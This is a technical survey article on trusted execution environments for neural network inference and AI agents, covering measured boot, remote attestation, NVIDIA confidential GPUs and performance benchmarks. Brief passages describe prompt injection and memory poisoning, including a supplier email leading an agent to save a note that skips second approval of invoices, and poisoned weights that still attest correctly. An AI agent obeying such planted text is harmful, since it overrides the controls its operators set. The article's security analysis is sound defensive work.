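# Trusted execution environments for neural network inference and stateful AI agents

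## How secure hardware measures software, and why models and agents fit badly

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and which can prove to an outsider what software it has loaded. Organisations use TEEs mainly on rented computers. Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but most programs must decrypt data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy it from memory. A TEE prevents this while the program runs. Some cryptographic methods compute on data without decrypting it, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the slowdown at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for interactive work with models of billions of parameters.

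Processor makers protect regions of different sizes. Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, in a region called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, libraries and applications. A confidential virtual machine, as this is called, can run existing software with few changes, which matters for a language model server that needs a full Linux system and graphics drivers. But it has a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Some recent graphics processors (GPUs) can also join the protected domain.

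Much of the vocabulary comes from an older device, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that accumulates hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them on request. Manufacturers have shipped TPMs since 2003, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* specification reached version 185 in March 2026. A TPM does not hide the computer's memory. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. It normally runs only a small amount of firmware, which its maker seldom changes.

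TEE designers assume an adversary who runs the host. Forough and colleagues describe a malicious infrastructure operator who controls the hypervisor (the program that creates and schedules virtual machines), the cloud's management software and the hardware's physical configuration. Such an operator can read unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic and decide when each virtual machine runs. As a countermeasure, Intel's TDX specification (2025) places an encryption engine at each memory controller. The hypervisor assigns a key number to each confidential virtual machine but cannot access the key. When an outside event interrupts the virtual machine, Intel's software saves the processor's registers in encrypted memory and loads synthetic values into them before the hypervisor takes over.

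The operator can still refuse to run the machine. Forough and colleagues also leave physical tampering beyond a platform's stated defences as a residual risk. A TEE does not protect against an outsider who hides instructions in a document, because the protected software will read the instructions and may follow them.

### Extending a register

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code, data or configuration, recorded by trusted hardware or software. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. If one bit of the file changes, the value changes completely, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a value. Computers load many components and security chips have few registers, so the chip folds all the hashes into one running value. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe how a TPM does this. Software cannot write to a register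 directly. It sends the chip the hash of a component, and the chip computes

new value = Hash(old value ‖ Hash(component)),

where ‖ means that the chip joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. This operation is an extension of the register.

The final value depends on every component and on their order. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM, stress that the hash cannot be reversed, so nobody can remove a measurement. Malicious software that loads third can add entries to the register but cannot remove its own. A register value identifies a sequence of extensions as long as nobody can find a second sequence with the same result. Osborn and Challener assume more than this, that the hash function is one-to-one, which is not strictly true because there are more possible files than hash values. The 20-byte SHA-1 hashes of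 the older TPM 1.2 no longer meet the weaker requirement in general, and TDX uses the longer SHA-384.

Measured boot applies the operation as a computer starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, extends a register with the hash and only then starts the bootloader, which does the same for the operating system kernel. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so its maker has to vouch for it. *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), also notes that a TPM does not actively collect values, so another component has to supply them. If that component skips a file, the register will contain no trace of the file, but the chip's signature on the register will still be valid.

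### From nonce to decision

Attestation is a signed statement of measurements that a remote party checks before trusting a system. The IETF architecture, RATS, divides the work into roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result, which the relying party uses to decide, for example, whether to send data. A reference value provider, often the software's publisher, gives the verifier the expected hashes. An endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the device's ability to measure and sign.

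Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a language model on a rented Intel server. The hospital is the relying party and, in this example, runs its own verifier. One exchange goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys and hashes the nonce together with the public key. It passes the hash to the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines, and asks for a report.
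3. The module builds a report from the virtual machine's measurements, the module's own measurement and version, and the hash it has just received. The processor adds an authentication code made with a key that only the processor can use. At this stage only the same machine can check the report.
4. The virtual machine passes the report through the host to a quoting enclave, a small SGX program. The enclave checks the authentication code and signs the contents with a key that traces back to an Intel certificate. The signed version is a quote.
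5. The verifier checks the signature and its certificates, the nonce, the version numbers, and each measurement against its reference value.
6. If everything passes, the hospital encrypts the notes so that only the holder of the private key from step 2 can read them.

The host carries the messages and can drop them, but altering them invalidates the signature. The signed contents must include the public key. Otherwise, an operator could forward a genuine quote from a genuine virtual machine while receiving the patient notes on another computer. In its specification, Intel expects the software to supply a key at this point. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, documentation for a commercial product, shows the same technique on AMD hardware, where the report contains a digest of the nonce and the connection's public key.

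The roles can also be reversed. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep customers from inspecting a machine learning model on the devices they bought. The device attests to the manufacturer's server, which then releases the model or the key that decrypts it. Here the weights' owner is the relying party, and the device's user is a potential attacker.

All of this depends on someone having published the correct hashes. A 2026 draft standard in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* proposes a common format for delivering reference values and endorsements to verifiers. According to its abstract, expecting every relying party to appraise complex evidence alone is unrealistic. For a fixed release of a program, the publisher only has to build the program, hash it, and publish the hash.

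### Launch time, run time and the gap after the check

Hardware can measure a virtual machine when it starts or while it runs, and TDX has separate registers for the two. As the hypervisor builds the machine, the TDX module feeds the address of each initial memory page into a launch register, followed by the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. A final command closes the register, after which no one can add pages this way. Intel expects the initial pages to hold virtual firmware and some empty working space, and states that most of the machine's code and data arrive later, so the launch register does not cover them.

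Intel provides four runtime registers for that later material. They start at zero and follow the TPM rule, in which the new value is the SHA-384 hash of the old value joined to the input. According to Linux kernel documentation (2025), the registers appear as files from version 6.16. A program inside the virtual machine can read the launch register but not change it. It extends a runtime register by writing exactly 48 bytes, the length of one SHA-384 hash, to the corresponding file.

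According to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024), the first version of AMD's technology, from 2016, let the owner of a virtual machine check its integrity only during launch. In the sequence AMD describes for SEV-SNP, which is much like the hospital's, the hypervisor launches the guest, the hardware collects measurements, and the owner compares them with expected values before sending secrets. The measurement field in the attestation report is still set at launch. Edgeless Systems uses it for a digest of the kernel, the initial file system and the boot parameters. To record later events, a developer can run a software TPM at a more privileged level inside the confidential virtual machine.

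A runtime register contains only what the software inside the machine writes to it. An attacker who takes over that software can add false entries, although the entries from before the takeover remain. According to Linux kernel documentation for an older Intel technology, tools for measuring a running kernel all assume the kernel was good to begin with. Runtime measurement therefore extends the trust established at launch but cannot replace launch measurement.

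A recent signature can cover old measurements. A verifier can ask for a quote today and receive hashes that the machine computed at boot three weeks ago. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce shows the attester signed the claims after the verifier generated the nonce, but not when the attester created them. Signed timestamps on individual claims would help, but many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock.

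Even a recent measurement describes only a past state of the system. The system may change after it produces its evidence and before the relying party acts on the result, or while the relying party's data are still inside. Security engineers call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. Birkholz and colleagues treat it as unavoidable and aim only to make the evidence recent enough for the relying party. More frequent attestation narrows the gap. But if a verifier requests evidence once a minute and the software takes a step every two seconds, thirty steps fit between checks, and if nothing extends a register during those steps, the next quote will contain the same measurements as the last. This is tolerable for a conventional server, because its code changes only when an administrator installs an update.

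### What a model server does

Inference, the running of a trained model, keeps the code fixed, but the model's size complicates measurement. A model with 70 billion weights, the numbers produced by training, occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than the memory of many single GPUs. Operators therefore split such a model over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results. Each GPU has its own memory and firmware, so a verifier needs evidence about the GPUs as well as the central processor (CPU). The RATS architecture describes this kind of system as a composite device and gives the example of a network router, in which a lead component collects evidence from every slot and forwards it.

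The server handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens (word fragments) at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache. For each token, a model with 80 layers might store eight keys and eight values per layer, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. Each token then adds about 328 kilobytes to the cache, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 3.3 gigabytes. Forough and colleagues list this cache among the things a confidential system has to protect, since it derives directly from what the user wrote.

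Servers also batch requests from several users, computing a token for each in one pass over the weights. The users' caches then share GPU memory, and the server software has to keep them apart because the hardware boundary encloses the whole batch and doesn't separate the users within it. The CPU directs the GPU through kernel launches, each of which is an instruction to run a small GPU program called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Decoding a single token can take hundreds of launches unless the software bundles them. A protected system has to secure the path between CPU and GPU, so the number of crossings affects its speed.

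In principle, though, plain inference fits the old scheme. The weights are a large file that somebody can hash once. The cache and the batch change constantly, but so does any database's working memory, and verifiers have never asked for a hash of that memory. If the server discards each conversation, the next user gets the same code and weights.

### What an agent does

An agent accumulates state as it runs instead of returning to its initial state. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, maintains state over many turns, carries out plans and acts through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, a conventional program runs a loop around the model. It assembles a context from standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and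 any relevant notes from earlier sessions, then sends it to the model. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, such as a database query, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The program may also save a note for future sessions.

Agent state is everything that shapes the agent's next step and changes as it runs: context, saved memory, tool list, permissions, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model. Forough and colleagues argue that this state plays the role that code plays in a conventional service, where fixed program logic determines which operation comes next. In an agent, the model chooses the next operation based on its context. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since conventional programs also read configuration files and scripts that redirect them. But developers can usually list those files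 in advance and hash them, whereas any web page an agent retrieves may change what it does. Chu describes a document that enters long-term memory during a routine search and alters the agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

### One line of memory

A small example shows where the measurement scheme gives way. Let F be the firmware of a confidential virtual machine, S the server code (including the program that runs the agent) and W the model weights. For simplicity, one register records all three, starting from R₀ = 0:

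R₁ = Hash(R₀ ‖ Hash(F))

R₂ = Hash(R₁ ‖ Hash(S))

R₃ = Hash(R₂ ‖ Hash(W))

The publishers of the three components release their hashes. The verifier independently computes R₃ from them, and the result matches the quote. The agent starts with an empty memory file, and after an hour it saves one line: "Invoices from the usual supplier need no second approval."

Suppose first that the software does not measure the memory file. The register still holds R₃, and every later quote passes. The attestation is correct, but the verifier cannot tell from it whether the agent has stopped asking for a second approval, the change that matters to the company paying the invoices.

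If the software does hash the new memory file, M, and extends the register, the value becomes R₄ = Hash(R₃ ‖ Hash(M)). No publisher could have foreseen that line, so none has released a reference value for R₄. A verifier that checks for equality will therefore reject the agent, even if the line is harmless. Deleting the line does not help, because the register cannot return to R₃ without a restart. Publishing every acceptable value in advance is impractical, because thirty optional notes already give more than a billion possible files, and two agents that saved the same notes in a different order would still have different register values.

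The usual remedy is an event log, in which the software lists everything it has measured. The verifier recomputes the register's value from this list. If the result matches the register, the verifier can check F, S and W against their reference values and consider M separately. It still has to decide whether M is acceptable, but it cannot judge an unfamiliar text from its hash alone, and the text itself may contain the confidential material the TEE is meant to protect.

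RATS does allow rules looser than equality, such as membership in a set, a range of values, or comparison with other claims (Birkholz et al.). A verifier could therefore accept any memory file signed by the measured server code. The signature would show which program wrote a line in the file, but not whether text in a supplier's email had led the agent to write it.

The builder of such a system has to decide whether to measure only code and weights or also instructions, tools, adapters and memory, and whether to do so at launch, at each change or before each consequential action. At an assumed two gigabytes per second, hashing 140 gigabytes takes 70 seconds, during which the server can't answer its first request. A new quote for every tool call would add a signature and a check to the agent's loop.

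A valid attestation result does not show how a model will behave, however thorough the hashing. Forough and colleagues note that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will still attest correctly, because the hash only identifies the file.

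## What a confidential GPU encrypts and what its report covers

A confidential virtual machine protects data while it stays in the CPU and its private memory. To run a language model, the virtual machine has to send the weights and every prompt to a GPU, usually over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards. Whoever runs the host can read or alter what passes over that bus. The GPU needs plaintext to compute, so a confidential GPU decrypts the virtual machine's traffic only after it arrives and blocks the host from accessing the memory that holds the plaintext.

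Researchers designed confidential GPUs before anyone sold one. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two early designs. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, but its designers could only emulate the change because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary. HIX (2019) changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but left the bus and the GPU's memory open to hardware attacks. NVIDIA built a proof of concept into its Ampere chips, according to a reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. It then sold the first commercial version with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) names Graphcore's IPU, a different type of AI processor, among the accelerators to which TEEs are spreading.

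### How outsiders studied the H100

NVIDIA has published little about how the H100's protection works internally. Its white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), is an overview. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together much of the rest from patents, talks, forum answers and their own experiments.

The kernel modules of NVIDIA's driver, which run inside the confidential virtual machine and control the GPU, are the only open-source part of the system. The researchers added logging code to these modules to record the commands and transfers passing through them. They also read the memory that the virtual machine shares with the GPU, working from the hypervisor as an attacker would. They wrote a program that deliberately caused memory faults. To see when NVIDIA's closed-source software encrypted something,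 they replaced the OpenSSL cryptography library with their own copy.

The researchers could not inspect the GPU's firmware or the upper layers of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, and they label what they write about those parts as speculation. NVIDIA's own material is inconsistent on some points. Its patents assign the signing of attestation reports to one security processor, while a company presentation assigns it to another. The researchers could not determine which is correct, but they argue that it makes no difference to security because users have to trust both processors anyway. Their method can show that the host could read a certain field under a certain driver version, but it cannot rule out faults in the parts they could not inspect.

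### From reset to the first program

Three small processors inside the GPU handle security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks firmware, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources, and the Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies signed commands, decrypts data and wipes memory. The following order combines the white paper with Gu and colleagues' account.

1. An administrator switches on confidential mode. The GPU can store the setting in a small permanent memory, and applies it at the next reset.
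2. Code in read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. On boards with a separate root-of-trust chip, that chip checks it too.
3. The driver in the virtual machine supplies two firmware images for the GSP. They lie in unprotected memory, so the FSP copies the first image and verifies its signature before letting it run. The first image then verifies the second.
4. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer's forum answer. The handover takes place inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it.
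5. The driver and the GSP open a session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. A Diffie–Hellman exchange gives both sides the same secret without either one sending it. On the H100 they derive 44 keys from it: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out.
6. Software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it.
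7. If the report passes, the user can put the GPU into its ready state, and CUDA programs may run.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives a different order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's own account, which is the better authority here, puts the keys first. An encrypted channel to the GPU therefore exists before anyone has appraised the GPU's firmware, and the customer's work is held back until software in the virtual machine sets the ready state. The CPU's measurements have to cover this software, because the GPU's report would protect nobody if an operator could replace the software with a version that skips step 6.

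### The protected region and the staging buffers

Confidential mode also turns on a firewall. With the mode off, the host can read an H100's control registers and device memory through address windows on the PCIe bus. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones matter and asked the company to explain them.

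The firewall also closes off the Compute Protected Region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. A compute engine that has accessed this region can no longer reach memory outside it, so a GPU program cannot write a prompt where the host could read it.

The H100 does not encrypt the contents of its protected memory region. Intel and AMD encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory because the memory chips sit on the motherboard, where someone could probe them. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package. Commercial descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, an architecture paper from the company Confidential.ai, write that confidential mode extends memory encryption to the GPU. Gu and colleagues state that the H100 relies on access control alone,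 which is consistent with NVIDIA's white paper, where data is decrypted on arrival in the protected region. When one customer's virtual machine gives up the GPU, SEC2 has to wipe the memory before the next customer gets it.

Encryption applies to traffic between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The CPU prevents devices from reading the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through staging buffers (NVIDIA calls them bounce buffers) in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. When the hospital from the earlier example sends a patient note, the virtual machine turns it into tokens in private memory, encrypts them with the key for traffic to the GPU and copies the ciphertext into a buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region, where the model computes the KV cache and the next token. The token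 returns the same way, encrypted with a different key.

The cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect any alteration. Each side also keeps a counter that is used in the encryption and advances with every message. If the host records a message and resends it later, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has advanced and the tag no longer matches.

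### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues identified six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Most of the data they could inspect was encrypted, but some of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not.

| Route | Protected | Still exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue headers and positions, which reveal activity; by changing them the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
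| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing, which separates 4,096-byte transfers from those of 256 bytes or less |
| Notices of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Management of shared CPU–GPU addresses | Contents of most commands, queues and completion signals | Queue positions and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory wiping | Integrity of the commands, through signatures | Contents of the commands, and completion signals that the host might alter |
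| CUDA programs and their data | Not observable in full | Not observable in full |

SEC2 can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, so it sends its job-completion signals unprotected over its channels. The researchers do not know why NVIDIA designed it that way.

These leaks are limited. Gu and colleagues report no case in which the host read a prompt or a weight on the five routes they could inspect. They saw the exposed fields directly in memory, but they present the manipulation of commands as a possibility, not an attack they carried out. In their slides for the MLSys 2026 conference, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that the H100 "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They recommend also encrypting the queue information, and making the timing constant or adding noise to it.

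The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but record no reply. They note that newer drivers sign wipe commands with a dedicated key, whereas earlier drivers reused a general one. A second new key, apparently intended for encrypting those commands, exists but is not yet used.

The CUDA route matters most to a model's owner because it carries weights, GPU kernels and their arguments. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's closed-source software fetch keys for this route and inferred what it should encrypt. On the newer B200 GPU, Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from GPU to CPU and counted 17,505 decryption calls during the copy, which together handled 8.44 gibibytes. This is consistent with encryption of all the bulk data, but it does not show whether smaller structures such as launch settings are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai,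 state that they did not audit security.

### What the GPU's report contains

The verifier, the software that checks the GPU, normally runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It first checks the GPU's identity. NVIDIA burns a secret device key into each chip during manufacture. At boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs the public half of the attestation key with the device key.

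A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU itself, and the driver supplies the rest, including NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own stored copy instead. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The verifier then sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in it, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference manifests, signed files in which NVIDIA lists the accepted hashes, and compares every record with those hashes. If any record doesn't match, the verifier concludes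 that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Secure boot alone would not be enough, because it accepts any firmware signed by NVIDIA, including a version with a known flaw. The settings also matter. The white paper describes a development mode that keeps all the encryption on but makes performance counters readable. NVIDIA normally disables those counters because they can reveal what a program is doing.

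The evidence strongly suggests that the 64 records do not cover GPU kernels, weights or the KV cache, although neither Gu and colleagues nor the white paper lists the records one by one. Gu and colleagues describe the contents as the device's identity, hashes of the VBIOS and other firmware, and current security settings. NVIDIA publishes the reference values for each driver and VBIOS version, and it cannot know the hash of a model that the hospital has fine-tuned. The verifier also checks the report before CUDA programs may run, when the kernels and weights have not yet reached the GPU and the KV cache does not exist. Two servers with identical firmware and settings would give the same GPU measurements even if one ran the hospital's approved model and the other a tampered copy.

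An older design did measure the GPU program itself. In *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), an SGX enclave on the same machine sends an ordinary A100 GPU a program that computes a checksum over its own code, starting from an unpredictable number. The program occupies all the GPU's processors and as many registers as it can, so an attacker who adds instructions must free registers by moving values to slower memory, where access takes 30 clock cycles instead of four. The enclave therefore rejects a checksum that is wrong or late. If the checksum passes, the program hashes the user's GPU kernel and runs it. This design needs no secret in the hardware, but the enclave must know the exact GPU configuration, and the checksum code must be as fast as the chip permits, because an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to forge the answer.

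With the H100, software in the virtual machine has to check the customer's weights and kernels. It can hash them before sending them to the GPU, and the encrypted channel then prevents the host from changing them in transit. The driver also runs in the virtual machine. The GPU's report identifies the driver version, but only CPU-side measurements can show that nobody altered the driver's code. The firewall protects the KV cache, which has no reference value to be checked against.

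NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. In the IETF's terms, it is both the endorser and the reference value provider. A passing report therefore shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA has approved. Because that firmware is closed source, outsiders cannot rebuild it from source or examine what it does.

### Binding the CPU's report to the GPU's

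Intel describes the CPU and GPU as independent TEEs, each with its own attestation service. A relying party can receive two valid reports without proof that they come from the same machine.

Suppose a dishonest operator owns two servers. Server A runs a confidential virtual machine with an unprotected GPU, and server B has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The hospital asks for a CPU quote and a GPU report, each with a fresh nonce, and the operator collects the quote from A and the report from B. Both signatures verify and all the hashes match. The nonces show only that each response is recent, so they don't reveal that the two devices are in different servers. If the hospital sends its notes to A, they end up in GPU memory that the host can read.

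The usual remedy is to let the virtual machine check its own GPU. The CPU quote must then cover the checking software, so that the hospital knows the software will refuse an unsuitable GPU. The software must also confirm that its encrypted session is with the GPU that signed the report. If the hospital wants to appraise the GPU evidence itself, the software could include a hash of the GPU report in the CPU quote field that already carries the hash of the nonce and the public key. Substituting a report from server B would then invalidate the quote.

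Two of the systems named above follow this pattern. In *C8s*, a design for protecting clusters of machines, the CPU is the trust anchor, and each node adds its GPU's evidence to a combined report. Schambach and colleagues put a module into the virtual machine's kernel, where the boot measurements cover it. The module has the driver attest the GPUs, and the system then submits the CPU and GPU reports to an attestation service that runs in its own TEE. If both reports meet the customer's policy, the service issues a signing key. The service releases decryption keys to the running application only after the module has used the signing key to sign a hash of that application. Schambach and colleagues added this application check because an administrator of Kubernetes, the common software for managing clusters, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine even when its CPU and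 GPU reports both pass. Intel and NVIDIA also offer a joint service for verifying TDX processors and H100 GPUs together.

When a workload uses several GPUs, the verifier needs a report from each one and may also need to check the switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA's announcement of multi-GPU support for Hopper, the attestation includes the configuration of the switches.

### What Blackwell changes

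GPUs that share a model communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. A customer therefore has to trust that nobody taps the links or switches inside the server.

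Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware for NVLink, but customers had to wait for software that used it. The white paper described the feature in August 2025, but release notes from the same month listed confidential mode on the B200 only for a single GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). A user later reported a working system with eight B200s and version 590 of the driver in another developer forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* By June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were running benchmarks on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink, so the feature has shipped. When NVLink is encrypted, the switches can no longer copy one GPU's data to many others at once, and software that relied on this has to transfer the data another way.

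Direct trusted I/O, which would eliminate the staging buffers, was not yet available in the same period. Under a protocol called TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU side, such as Intel's TDX module, authenticates the GPU and checks its measurements, and the virtual machine then decides whether to admit it. The PCIe hardware encrypts the link, and the GPU reads and writes the virtual machine's private memory directly. This would bind the CPU and GPU more tightly than software in the virtual machine can, because the CPU's trusted component takes part in the check. However, it would also widen the trust boundary, because a faulty or compromised GPU, which at present can reach only shared pages, could reach private ones. Intel therefore requires the virtual machine to include the device in its trusted computing base.

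NVIDIA's white paper describes direct access in one place as an alternative for Blackwell with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, and in another as a future feature. Later evidence favours the second reading. Gu and colleagues cite release notes for driver 590, under which both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more to follow in later releases. A few months later, Asad and Grunseid found the buffers still in use with driver 595.

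Protecting a whole rack would require covering many servers' worth of GPUs. NVIDIA gives a limit of eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink for its HGX B200 and B300 systems, and the white paper gives the same limit for one confidential virtual machine. Neither the white paper nor Gu and colleagues' study describes a larger protected domain. Asad and Grunseid did not benchmark transfers between servers, but they expect them to be harder under confidential computing than transfers within one machine.

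## Benchmarks of steady inference

Confidential mode slows a GPU mainly when data or commands leave a chip. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU, and confidential mode lengthened the run from 7,029 to 7,038 milliseconds, about 0.1%. A model server, however, sends commands to its GPU for every token and reads every token back. Once a model has loaded, published losses in throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second for all its users, range from under 1% to more than half. Most of that variation comes from the serving software and the workload.

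### One host, protection on and off

The most detailed B200 tests come from Asad and Grunseid, whose employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential inference and so benefits from a low measured overhead. In June 2026 they ran models on an Intel host with eight B200s, with and without protection. Each pair of runs used the same GPUs, system disk and copy of the model. Only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection changed, so the results give the combined overhead of protecting CPU and GPU. The researchers rebooted before each run because a GPU left in an unclear state by earlier programs had made a 2% loss look like 16%. Many of their figures come from single runs, which they say vary by about two percentage points.

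They attribute the losses to the path between CPU and GPU, where each operation takes extra time however little data it carries, and to the links between GPUs, where the slowdown depends on how much data the GPUs exchange.

### The price of a kernel launch

A kernel launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted command channel. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes.

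The worked example is Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on one B200 under vLLM, a widely used serving program. The server handled eight requests at once, so each decode step produced eight tokens.

- Without protection it produced 1,772 tokens a second, and 8 ÷ 1,772 gives 4.51 milliseconds per step.
- With protection it produced 1,179 tokens a second, or 6.79 milliseconds per step.

The difference is 2.28 milliseconds. The researchers explain it with a simple model:

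added time per step ≈ launches per step × 12 microseconds

About 185 launches account for all of the 2.28 milliseconds added to each step, and throughput falls by a third. The added time is the same however long the step takes, so it reduces throughput less when larger batches make each step longer. The projected loss is about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

A CUDA graph avoids most of the launches. The software records the kernels of a step once, in order, then replays them all with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tried this on a small program that imitates decoding and makes about 181 launches per step. When the program launched every kernel separately, protection raised the step time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When one graph held the entire step, protection raised it from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or 4%. vLLM gets only part of this benefit because it breaks the recording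 at every attention layer.

Benchmarks on other Blackwell hardware also show that confidential computing slows kernel launches. Verma and Drean (2026) report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that launch time on B300s rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. Both work for Tinfoil, which runs a confidential inference service. In vLLM, they found that the overhead was 25 to 35 percentage points higher with CUDA graphs off than with them on. The extra launch time roughly doubled when they added a second GPU, which they could not explain. Asad and Grunseid similarly report about 31 microseconds per launch with all eight B200s in one protected group.

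The match between model and example is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers obtained the figure of 185 launches by dividing the time difference by the time added per launch, and they report no separate count. In the imitation program, 181 launches at 12 microseconds each should have added 2.2 milliseconds, but protection added 3.7. Later in the paper, they cite the same vLLM result as an example of a different problem, a copy that blocks the scheduler.

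### A copy that blocks the scheduler

After each decode step, the CPU has to read the new tokens back from the GPU. With overlap scheduling, an ordinary server starts this small copy in the background and prepares the next step in the meantime, so the GPU always has work waiting. In confidential mode, the tokens pass through the encrypted staging buffers, and the call that starts the copy does not return until the copy is complete. The scheduler can't prepare the next step until then, so the GPU has to wait for work.

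Asad and Grunseid tested this with Qwen3-8B on the standard release of SGLang, another serving program. Protection cut throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests, from 3,828 to 2,513 tokens a second, and by 39% with 64 requests. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and the extra idle time lowered its power draw from 687 to 543 watts. If launches alone caused the loss in throughput, larger batches should have reduced it, but they did not.

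The same GPU lost only 1.7 to 2.8% with Nemotron-3-Super-120B because the model's design already forces SGLang to run its steps without overlap.

The patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread, which waits in the scheduler's place. On a patched server running Qwen2.5-72B, protected and unprotected runs differed by −0.2% to 0.6% for 1 to 32 requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst 6.5%. But the 34 to 39% and "under 1%" figures come from different models, and a fixed delay would have hurt the 72-billion-parameter model less than the eight-billion one even without the patch, because each of its steps takes longer. The better evidence that the patch works is a single-GPU comparison, in which Asad and Grunseid report that it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. They do not name the model there, though the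 times are close to those of Qwen3-8B, which needed 5.48 milliseconds without protection.

Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another company in the field, found the same problem in vLLM. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 simultaneous requests and recorded these throughputs in tokens per second:

| Scheduling | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped (vLLM's default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
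| One step after another | 4,153 | 4,104 |

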